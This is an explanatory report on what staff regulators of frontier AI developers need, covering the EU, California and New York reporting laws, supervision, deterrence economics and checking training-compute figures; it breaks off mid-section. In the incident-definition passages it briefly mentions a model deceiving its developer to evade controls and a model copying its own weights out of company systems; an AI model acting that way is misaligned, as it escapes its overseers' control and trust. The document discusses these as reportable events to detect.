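# What expertise regulators of frontier AI developers need

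## What does a regulator of frontier AI developers have to check?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring these companies to report on their models. Between them, the laws cover the computing power used to train a model, the results of safety tests, and serious accidents. Officials have to judge whether the reports are true, but most of what they know about the models comes from the companies themselves.

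Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before the model is finished. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The result depends in part on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out the model's best performance. A safety framework is the developer's own written protocol for assessing and reducing the most serious risks from its models. A critical safety incident is an event involving a frontier model that the law requires the developer to report. The legal definition covers fewer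 events than the name suggests.

### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate outputs such as text or speech. Article 53, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires providers of such models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

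Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the large-scale harms to health, security or society that the most capable models could cause. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the law presumes that a model belongs in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. In one of the Commission's worked examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that speed, a developer would need about 5.6 million chip-hours to reach the threshold.

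*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification must include the information that shows the model crosses the threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and officials then have to decide whether the argument is sufficiently substantiated. They may also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has told them about it.

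Once a model is in the class, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires its provider to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists them as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

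California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher and adds a revenue test. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an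 imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act borrows most of this wording. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. The thresholds in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's, but the deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them.

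| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Above 10^25 FLOP (presumed systemic risk) | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Above $500 million, for the fuller duties | Above $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| Main documents | Notification; technical documentation and evaluation results on request | Public framework and model report; summaries of internal-use risk to the state | As in California, plus an ownership statement |
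| Incident deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Enacted 29 September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

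The word "incident" covers different events on the two sides of the Atlantic. In both American laws it has four meanings:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
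- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If someone steals a copy of a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft falls outside the first of these definitions, but it would probably be reportable in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

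Training compute determines which developers the two American laws cover, but neither law requires developers to report a compute figure. A company that judges itself to be below the threshold reports nothing. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem, because SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review of the definitions, whether parties other than the developer could verify them.

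### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

A frontier developer knows more about its models than its regulator does, an imbalance economists call information asymmetry. The developer holds the training logs, chooses the evaluations, decides how hard to test the model, and sees the attempts that were never reported. It is usually the first to notice that something has gone wrong, and the regulator receives a summary afterwards.

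The minimum detail required in the summary varies by law. California's form for reporting a critical safety incident has four required parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of the model was involved. Signatories of the European Code promise more, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. Both American laws let developers black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. Developers must keep the full version for five years, but neither law sets out a procedure for an official to read it.

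Regulators also depend on developers' safety frameworks. A large developer breaks the law in California or New York if it fails to follow the framework it wrote for itself, so examiners have no common standard to apply. For each company, an examiner has to work out what the framework means by a dangerous level of capability, what evidence would show that a model had reached it, and whether the company did what it had promised to do at that point.

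### Three ways a report can be wrong

A developer might report the same wrong number because of an honest error, a favourable reading of a vague rule, or a deliberate lie. For example, it might tell the Commission that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model, which is below the European threshold, when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.

Perhaps its engineers mistakenly assumed that their chips ran at 30% of peak speed on average when the real figure was 45%, which alone accounts for the gap. To catch this, the regulator needs somebody who can redo the calculation and who knows the normal range for each input well enough to notice an odd one. But the European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer's best judgement is that the result lies within 30% of the reported figure. A reported estimate of 8 × 10^24 could therefore be acceptable even if the true value was as high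 as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The invented case lies outside that margin, but not far outside.

Alternatively, the engineers may have measured everything correctly, and the dispute is about what to count. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate private synthetic data (training text that another model has written), even for samples the developer threw away, but excludes failed experiments in synthetic data if the developer discarded the results. Our developer used 4 × 10^24 FLOP on a synthetic-data project and filed the whole project under failed experiments, even though it kept some of the output.

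To detect this, the examiner has to know both the rule and how laboratories ordinarily run such projects, because checking the arithmetic will not reveal it. She can then see which other classification was open to the developer and what total it would have given. The American laws leave similar room for judgment elsewhere. Someone working for the developer makes the initial decision about whether a model's deception "materially" raised catastrophic risk, and about the day on which the company can be said to have discovered an incident.

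In the last version of the story, the developer knows that the total is 1.2 × 10^25 but reports the lower figure and alters the inputs to match. Recalculating the total then makes the report look sounder than it is, because the sum comes out right. Evidence that the report's author did not prepare can help, such as records the company made for another purpose or an interview with an engineer who was there. Gathering it is investigators' work, but they must know which records a training run normally leaves behind to notice that one is missing. SB 53 protects some potential whistleblowers, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can send tips to California's Attorney General, whose staff need to be able to understand them.

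The legal consequences depend on which of the three it was. California and New York both forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith alone does not excuse a careless evaluation, so the state may have to show what a competent developer would have done, which is a technical question. In the EU, as the law firm Orrick (2024) points out, providers face fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

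### Supervision

Much of the work described so far goes beyond receiving documents and is known as supervision. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills describes supervision as access to non-public information outside the normal investigatory process, combined with discretion over what to do with it. His model is banking. Bank supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, look at new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. They choose whether to respond with a private conversation or a formal sanction.

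For AI, he proposes that the law forbid certain activities, such as training above a set amount of compute, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would start by filing regular reports. Supervisors could then ask for more about anything that concerned them, sit in on internal meetings, and learn about new capabilities before the public did. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. He argues that this suits a field where companies know far more than governments and the worst risks are still speculative, because officials can learn before they commit to rigid rules. The abstract of his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases where no other form of regulation would work and where the goal outweighs the danger of giving public servants so much discretion.

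The EU comes closest to this account. The Commission may request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

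SB 53 gives the regulator much less power. It tells the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and lets the Attorney General sue, but gives the Office no power of its own to demand further documents or test a model. New York's law falls in between. The state's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, and a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current ownership statement on file, which is a weak version of the condition Wills has in mind.

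Checking a form and supervising a company are different jobs that need different staff. A Californian model report includes the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A clerk can confirm that all of this is present. The report also contains a summary of the developer's risk assessment, but nobody can tell from the summary alone whether it is fair, so a supervisor would ask for the assessment itself. She must know what such a document ought to contain, recognise when the company's researchers give her an evasive answer about it, and decide whether the problem calls for a phone call or a delayed launch. A wrong decision could hold up a harmless product or let a dangerous one through.

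Wills accepts that supervisory agencies need enough technical expertise to engage meaningfully with developers, and that they must compete with those developers to hire it. He also acknowledges that supervisors could make arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, and hold secrets that would attract hackers, but he thinks none of these problems is fatal. He argues mainly from the long use of supervision in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, and gives no figures on how well supervisors in those fields perform.

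His strongest objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the firms it oversees. He thinks the risk is especially high where industry pays much more than government, as it does in AI. Discretion adds to the risk because a supervisor has no fixed rule to point to when a developer's experts tell her she has misunderstood the science. She has to rely on her own judgement, and if she cannot follow their argument, she may well be talked out of acting.

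## What can lawyers and economists do, and what do they miss?

Agencies that police large companies for unfair competition and misleading claims rely heavily on lawyers and employ fewer economists. The Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department had 671 staff at the end of fiscal year 2021, according to the US government's annual competition report to the OECD. Of these, 335 were attorneys and 157 were paralegals, together making up 73% of the division. Another 49, or 7%, were economists. Any engineers or data scientists were among the remaining 130.

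The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares antitrust enforcement with the division and also protects consumers from fraud. It employed the equivalent of 1,224 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025 and wants funding for 1,183 in 2027, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. A separate FTC table gives 1,292 for 2024, so the agency is shrinking. The FTC counts its staff by task, not by profession. Of the 583 posts it plans for consumer protection, 38 are for "litigation technology and analysis" and 3 are for economic and consumer policy analysis.

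Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is shrinking too. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists 1,001 full-time-equivalent staff on 31 March 2026, down from 1,130 a year earlier, and breaks them down by grade. In its *Report on Competition Policy 2025*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, asks for the European Commission's competition department, DG COMP, to have "sufficient human and technological resources", but gives no staff numbers. Only the Antitrust Division's figures show the balance between professions, and the other agencies may have a different balance.

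### Technology units and technical regulators

Some of these agencies have added technologists. The CMA began recruiting data scientists for its Data, Technology and Analytics unit in 2018, and the FTC opened an Office of Technology in 2023. Case teams could then ask a colleague to examine an app or a pricing algorithm instead of hiring a consultant or relying on the company's explanation.

The technologists mostly support cases that other people run. In its budget justification, the FTC lists the Office of Technology among the offices that support its three bureaus, alongside International Affairs and Policy Planning, and credits it with no particular case, so its effect on the agency's results is hard to judge. The CMA's staff training programme now covers digital and data skills as well as law and economics. The authority also had 41 people on loan from elsewhere during the year, partly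 to obtain "niche skills". A data scientist who has spent years analysing prices would have useful habits for reviewing a developer's compute report, but she may never have trained a large model.

Regulators in other fields rely much more on technical staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants full time. The Federal Aviation Administration employs pilots, mechanics and engineers to check airlines and aircraft designs. At the Food and Drug Administration, doctors, chemists and statisticians review the data from drug trials. These agencies also need lawyers, but they don't expect them to decide whether a reactor vessel is sound.

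The kind of evidence each agency handles explains much of the difference. In September 2025 the FTC sued the property websites Zillow and Redfin, alleging that Zillow had paid Redfin to stop competing for rental advertising. An agreement between two companies is important evidence in a case like that, and a lawyer can read it and an economist can estimate its value.

The FTC's case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, depended on a different kind of fact. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing put the figure at 53%, which is little better than tossing a coin if half the texts in the test were human-written. A lawyer can see that "98 percent" is a factual claim, but somebody has to run the tool on texts of known origin to find out whether it is true. Many of the statements in a frontier developer's report also need this kind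 of testing.

Congress has already given the FTC one job that, by the agency's own account, it lacked the resources and expertise to do effectively. A 1991 banking law made the FTC responsible for certain rules on deposit institutions without federal insurance. Since 1992 Congress has barred the agency from spending money on some or all of these duties. Since 2006 the ban has let the FTC enforce the requirement that these institutions tell customers they have no federal insurance, which is easy to check, but it still covers the law's "look-alike" provisions.

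### What lawyers contribute

An examiner may be certain that a report is false but unable to act on it. Lawyers work out what the agency can legally demand, what it can do with the answer, and whether a court will agree. For four decades the FTC used one section of its founding statute to recover billions of dollars for consumers. In April 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section did not allow the agency to demand this money (US report to the OECD). The FTC had to ask Congress to restore the power.

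Courts also overturn decisions because of how officials reached them. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled a €997 million fine that the Commission had imposed on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because officials had not properly recorded meetings with other companies. A regulator of AI developers could lose a case in the same way. If one of its engineers has an informal call with an engineer at the developer and neither takes notes, the agency may be unable to use what it learned.

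Lawyers can also make it harder for developers to interpret requests in their own favour. A lawyer can draft a request that requires a separate compute figure for each category, including discarded synthetic data, instead of a single total, but she needs an engineer to tell her which categories exist. A developer that still leaves something out has then given a false answer to a specific question, which is much easier to punish than an optimistic reading of a vague one.

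### What economists contribute

Economists at the FTC mainly advise on cases. The *FTC Bureau of Economics History* (2018) says they advise both the legal staff who investigate a case and the commissioners who decide what to do about it. They also argue for competition in public debate and write studies of particular industries, which was once their primary role. The FTC now plans to train some of its economists to testify in order to save money on outside expert witnesses, the trade news service MLex (2026) reported. An AI regulator that goes to court will also have to choose whether its own staff or outside experts explain a training run to the judge.

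Economists can also estimate what a regulator's actions are worth. The CMA calculates that its work saved consumers an average of about £3.3 billion a year over the three years to March 2026, at a cost of £134 million a year. Almost half of the benefit came from market studies and market investigations. An agency has an interest in overstating its own value, but making the estimate forces it to consider where extra spending would do the most good.

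The most useful economic question for an AI regulator may be how much a developer stands to gain from a false report. An economist can estimate how much revenue the company would lose from a three-month product delay, or how much it would save by staying below a legal threshold, and then compare the gain with the penalty for false reporting.

### When misreporting pays

Economists have analysed penalties in this way since Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968. Suppose that a developer would gain an amount G by filing a false report. Let q be the chance that the regulator inspects the report, and d the chance that an examiner who looks at a false report recognises it as false, known as the detection rate. F is the fine. The developer pays only if the regulator inspects and the examiner recognises the falsehood, which happens with probability q × d. The fine it should expect, on average, is therefore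 q × d × F. A developer that cares only about money gains from misreporting when

G > q × d × F

A hypothetical developer would gain €150 million from a false report and faces a fine of €600 million. Under the EU's cap of 3% of turnover, a company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined that much. The regulator inspects half of all reports, and its examiners recognise one false report in five.

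| What the regulator does | q | d | Expected fine | Result of misreporting for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps things as they are | 0.5 | 0.2 | €60m | Gains €90m |
| Inspects every time | 1.0 | 0.2 | €120m | Gains €30m |
| Hires examiners who recognise more | 0.5 | 0.6 | €180m | Loses €30m |

With the original examiners, even inspecting every report (q = 1) would not deter this developer. The regulator could instead seek a larger fine, but it would have to exceed €1.5 billion, which the 3% cap allows only for companies with sales above €50 billion. If the regulator keeps inspecting half of all reports, it needs examiners who recognise more than half of the false reports they inspect.

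The result depends on the numbers. If the examiners had started with a detection rate of 0.3, inspecting every report would have been enough, because the expected fine would have been €180 million. Doubling q, d or F doubles the expected fine. The case for spending money on d in particular is that few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could plausibly inspect every one of their reports. After that, it could increase the expected fine only by raising the detection rate or the fine itself, and legislators set the maximum fine. The values of d in the table are invented, and estimating how far expertise raises detection requires evidence from other industries.

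The formula also shows that better examiners are not enough when fines are too low. Even if California inspected every report and recognised every false one, its maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not by itself deter a developer that stood to gain $150 million, unless prosecutors could prove at least 150 separate violations.

Courts can deter developers more strongly if they can take away the gain as well as impose a fine, a power close to the one the FTC lost in *AMG*. The developer then risks F + G instead of F. If the regulator inspects half of all reports in the example, the detection rate it needs falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

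The simple model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Reputation.** A developer caught lying may lose customers and investors. If exposure would cost it another €400 million, inspecting every report would be enough even at d = 0.2, because the expected loss would be €200 million. But the developer suffers this loss only if somebody finds out, so it too depends on detection.
- **Criminal liability.** Where the law allows prosecution, individuals may go to prison. An employee who would receive little of the €150 million has good reason to refuse to sign a false report.
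- **Honest error.** A developer that does not know its report is wrong has no gain to weigh against a fine. The threat of a penalty may make it check more carefully, but an examiner who can spot the mistake is useful even if the agency never fines anybody.
- **Tips.** A whistleblower can expose a false report that no examiner has looked at.

Another omission is false accusation. Examiners can raise d by being more suspicious, but they will then reject more true reports as well. Let a be the chance that an examiner judges an honest report to be false and the developer is fined. Honest developers now expect to pay q × a × F, so telling the truth saves them only q × (d − a) × F. If d is 0.6 and a is 0.1 in the example, the saving is €150 million, which equals the gain from lying, so the fine no longer deters lying. The regulator therefore needs staff who can tell true reports from false ones.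 Fair procedure also helps, because a developer that can see the case against it and reply can try to correct the examiner's mistake before being fined.

### Evasion specialists and misuse specialists

An economist can show that d is too low, but raising it takes people who can recognise a false report. Two kinds of specialist can help. An evasion specialist knows how regulated companies avoid rules or slant their reports. Tax inspectors and forensic accountants have this skill in their own fields. A misuse specialist knows how people use AI models to cause harm. She might be a virologist, or a security researcher whom companies used to pay to break into their networks.

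Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives attackers no meaningful help in breaking into computer systems. The misuse specialist asks whether the test included the steps that real attackers find difficult. The evasion specialist asks whether the developer tested the version it released, how many times it ran the test, and who decided which runs to report. If the agency employed only the misuse specialist, she might approve a well-designed test without realising that the developer had left out the worst results. The evasion specialist could confirm that the developer had reported every run but, working alone, miss that the test was too easy to be informative.

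An experienced enforcement lawyer already has part of the evasion specialist's skill, because she has read many evasive letters and knows that an answer to a slightly different question is often a warning sign. She is less likely to know which records a training run produces, or to notice when a developer's account of one is unusual. An engineer who has worked at a frontier laboratory knows these things, but may never have had to consider whether a colleague was lying.

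Some misuse testing may be easier to staff than expected. In Marketplace's *First stop on the road to regulating AI?*, a radio report from March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that he tested models mainly by writing prompts in plain text. He thought that plenty of AI safety jobs did not require a doctorate in computer science or mathematics. Clark's company is one that regulators would examine, and he was speaking when testers mostly typed questions into chatbots. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack by itself requires someone who can build a realistic network for it to attack and understand what it did there. Even a text-only test needs someone who can tell whether the model's answer would work.

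*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments need technical staff when they decide which risks matter, when they turn those priorities into rules, and when they check whether developers comply. If an agency borrows an engineer only for the last stage, its rules may require things nobody can measure. The paper also found that many risks had no reliable evaluation, and that there was no method for verifying whether somebody was training a large model. Without these tools, even excellent examiners cannot raise the detection rate very far.

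The same researchers argue that technology alone cannot solve governance problems, because decisions about AI involve values as well as facts. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told Marketplace that public bodies should hire more social scientists, including economists and anthropologists, and that "we cannot regulate or oversee this technology just from the technical side."

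Her argument is strongest for harms that depend on how people use a model, such as whether lonely users come to rely on a chatbot. Social scientists could also help with supervision. A researcher who has studied how organisations handle accidents might learn from interviewing a developer's staff that engineers have stopped reporting near misses because their managers ignore them. The same researcher would be much less useful for checking a compute figure.

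## Who can tell whether a developer has misreported its training compute?

An examiner can estimate the compute used to train a model either from the model's size and the amount of training data or from the chips used. Both methods are simple multiplication, so the hard part is knowing whether the inputs are right.

### Estimating from the model

A language model's parameters are essentially its weights, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, build up the estimate as follows:

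1. To process one token, the model performs about 2 operations for each parameter. This is the forward pass.
2. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This backward pass costs about twice as much, or 4 operations per parameter.
3. Together they make 6 operations per parameter for each token.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

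Suppose a developer declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is over the European threshold of 10^25 and under the American one of 10^26.

The formula counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. Many models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had 2 trillion parameters but used 400 billion for each token, the answer would still be 3.6 × 10^25, and an examiner who multiplied by the full 2 trillion would get a figure five times too high. The formula also leaves out some of the work of processing long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, so the estimate was only about 6% too low.

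### Estimating from the hardware

Training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

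In the example, the developer's records show 20,000 chips with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. They ran for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 7,776,000 × 0.40 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 1.7 times the declared figure. At 65% utilisation the total would reach 10^26 operations, the American threshold. An examiner who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed utilisation was in the usual range, could narrow the total only to between 3.1 × 10^25 and 9.2 × 10^25 operations.

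She can also go wrong by using the wrong peak speed. Chips work about twice as fast when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and 9.9 × 10^14 is the 16-bit speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. If the developer trained in 8-bit format and achieved 40% of the 8-bit peak, the true total would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, over the American threshold.

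### Explaining the gap

A gap of 1.7 times does not prove misreporting. Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. They suggest treating a gap of more than 10 times as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold seems too high for deciding when to ask questions, because a developer could leave out half of its compute and stay far below it. The gap in the example also exceeds the EU's 30% margin of error, which would raise the declared figure only to 4.7 × 10^25.

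The declared total would match the hardware records if the chips had averaged 23% utilisation, which is low but possible. If 40% is correct, the examiner needs to know how the developer measured it. Engineers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the model processes per second. If the developer did the same, the chips processed about 26 trillion tokens, and the developer has to account for the 11 trillion it did not declare.

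| Possible explanation | Is the declared figure wrong? | Records that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips repeated some calculations to save memory | No | Training settings; how the developer measured utilisation |
| Other jobs, such as testing, shared the chips | No | The cluster's log of every job it ran |
| The chips were idle for part of the 90 days | No | Failure and restart logs |
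| The model read some of the data more than once, and the developer counted it once | Yes, perhaps by mistake | Running count of tokens processed |
| The developer left out a later stage of training | Yes, if the rules count that stage | Dated copies of the model saved during training |
| The model has more active parameters than declared | Yes | Configuration file and the weights themselves |
| The chips also trained a second model | No, but another report may be missing | Job logs, storage records and interviews |

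Repeated calculations can account for much of the gap. Chips often discard intermediate results to free up memory, then compute them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave these repeats out. If the developer in our example had the same overhead, removing it would bring 6.2 × 10^25 down to 4.1 × 10^25, which is within 30% of the declared figure. This correction is valid only if the 40% came from counting operations on the chips. A figure based on tokens per second already excludes the repeats, so they couldn't explain the gap.

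Repeated data can have an even larger effect. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the formula should use about 10 trillion tokens. An honest employee could easily copy the smaller number from a description of the dataset.

Somebody who has run large training jobs is best placed to sort through these explanations, because she would know what to ask for and what genuine records look like. Erben and colleagues mention that a chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3 on some 16,000 chips. The logs of a 90-day run on 20,000 chips should therefore show hundreds of interruptions. If the developer's logs show almost none, it may have edited them or written them afterwards. An accountant or lawyer might well take the clean log as a sign of good management.

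### What the developer has to count

Two honest developers can do the same work and report different totals because they disagree about what belongs in them. According to the National Law Review, New York's total includes the original training plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modifications that the developer applies afterwards. The Commission's guidelines are more detailed, but they say that the list of exclusions may change as the technology does.

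Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The compute it uses is easy to calculate, because the same formula applies, and is often small. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B used about 1% as much compute as the main training run.

Compute is harder to check for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another 6. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one it trains on, it uses 20 operations on generation for every 6 on learning. Generation is then 77% of the compute, and an engineer who applied the usual formula to the training tokens would miss all of it. In AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught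 itself the board game Go, generating a move took about 500 times as much compute as learning from it.

Under the European Commission's general rule, compute spent on the attempts should count, because they contribute to the model's capabilities, but compute used to train a separate scoring model does not. The developer therefore has to divide the project's compute between the two, and an examiner may not be able to check that split from the developer's hardware records. Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation logs can't separate two processes running on the same chip.

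Experts disagree about whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving it out if other models could also learn from the data, since the data then resembles any other dataset. They noted that the AI Act's recitals support counting it, and the Commission chose to count it unless the data is publicly accessible. New York's list, as the National Law Review gives it, does not mention synthetic data. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 6 × 10^25 to generate private data for it, its lawyers could argue that the New York total is 5 × 10^25, which is under the threshold, while the state could argue for 1.1 × 10^26, which is over it.

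Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a bigger gap between compute and capability. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the larger model from the small model's total. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore stay below the European threshold even if training the larger model took 10^26. The compute the larger model uses to generate private training data for the small one does count.

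In the EU, an abandoned run counts toward training compute if the developer reused its weights, for instance by starting the final run from a copy saved during the abandoned one. It doesn't count if the only benefit was what the staff learned from it. An examiner can check this by asking where the final run's starting weights came from.

New York adds affiliates' revenue together when it decides whether a developer is "large", but its compute rule refers to modifications that "the developer" applies. If one subsidiary trains a model and another fine-tunes it, the examiner has to determine whether they are the same developer. That depends on contracts and ownership, so she will need a lawyer's help.

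The European Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, method and the uncertainty in the result. The National Law Review advises companies to write a memorandum on whether New York's law covers them, and to include their computing assumptions. An examiner should ask for these documents early. A company that wrote down its reasons before anyone questioned its total will find it harder to change them afterwards.

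### Evidence from outside the developer

So far, the examiner has relied almost entirely on the developer's records. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing one estimate with another can't reliably expose fraud, because the same company supplies the inputs to both. They say direct verification would require the regulator, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware. Without that access, a regulator can look for evidence held by electricity suppliers, cloud companies and chip sellers.

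A data-centre and power analyst can check whether the declared chips could have used the electricity on the bill. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the cluster needs 28 megawatts and uses about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill for 100 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the site had more chips than declared or ran them longer. The AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. The analyst will find it harder to tell how much useful work the chips did, or which model they were training.

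A forensic accountant can do a similar check on spending. The example run took 43 million chip-hours, which would have cost $86 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That spending should appear somewhere in the company's accounts. Cloud providers also keep detailed billing records of what each customer uses. But Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand these records, and they estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The records are also less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same corporate group. The accountant would then have to follow internal charges from one subsidiary to another.

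She would also recognise the tactic of splitting a training run between cloud providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it with "structuring", in which people break up payments to stay below the limits in anti-money-laundering rules. Each provider sees only its own part of the run. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), earlier researchers argued that regulators could detect this if each provider could tell training from other kinds of work. Somebody would still have to combine the information from different providers, as bank investigators do with payments.

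Export-control investigators look for chips whose location doesn't match the paperwork. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. Prosecutors said the company and its owner had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using shipping papers that misdescribed the goods and concealed their destination. They also said the two had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that conspirators had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

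To build a case like this, investigators have to trace payments, compare customs forms with the contents of crates, and find out who is really buying. They don't need to know how to train a model. The defendants broke export law and were not accused of misreporting a training run, but a regulator would need the same skills to find a cluster that a developer had left off its list. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, roughly a quarter of the cluster in our example. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners, built partly from chip sellers' reports of large sales. Few companies own clusters of this size, so a regulator would probably need this kind of investigator only occasionally.

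### What compute verification research can establish

Researchers are also trying to verify compute without trusting the developer's records. Most recent experiments test whether a chip is training a model at all, rather than running a finished one or doing something else, but this is a narrower question than a regulator would ask.

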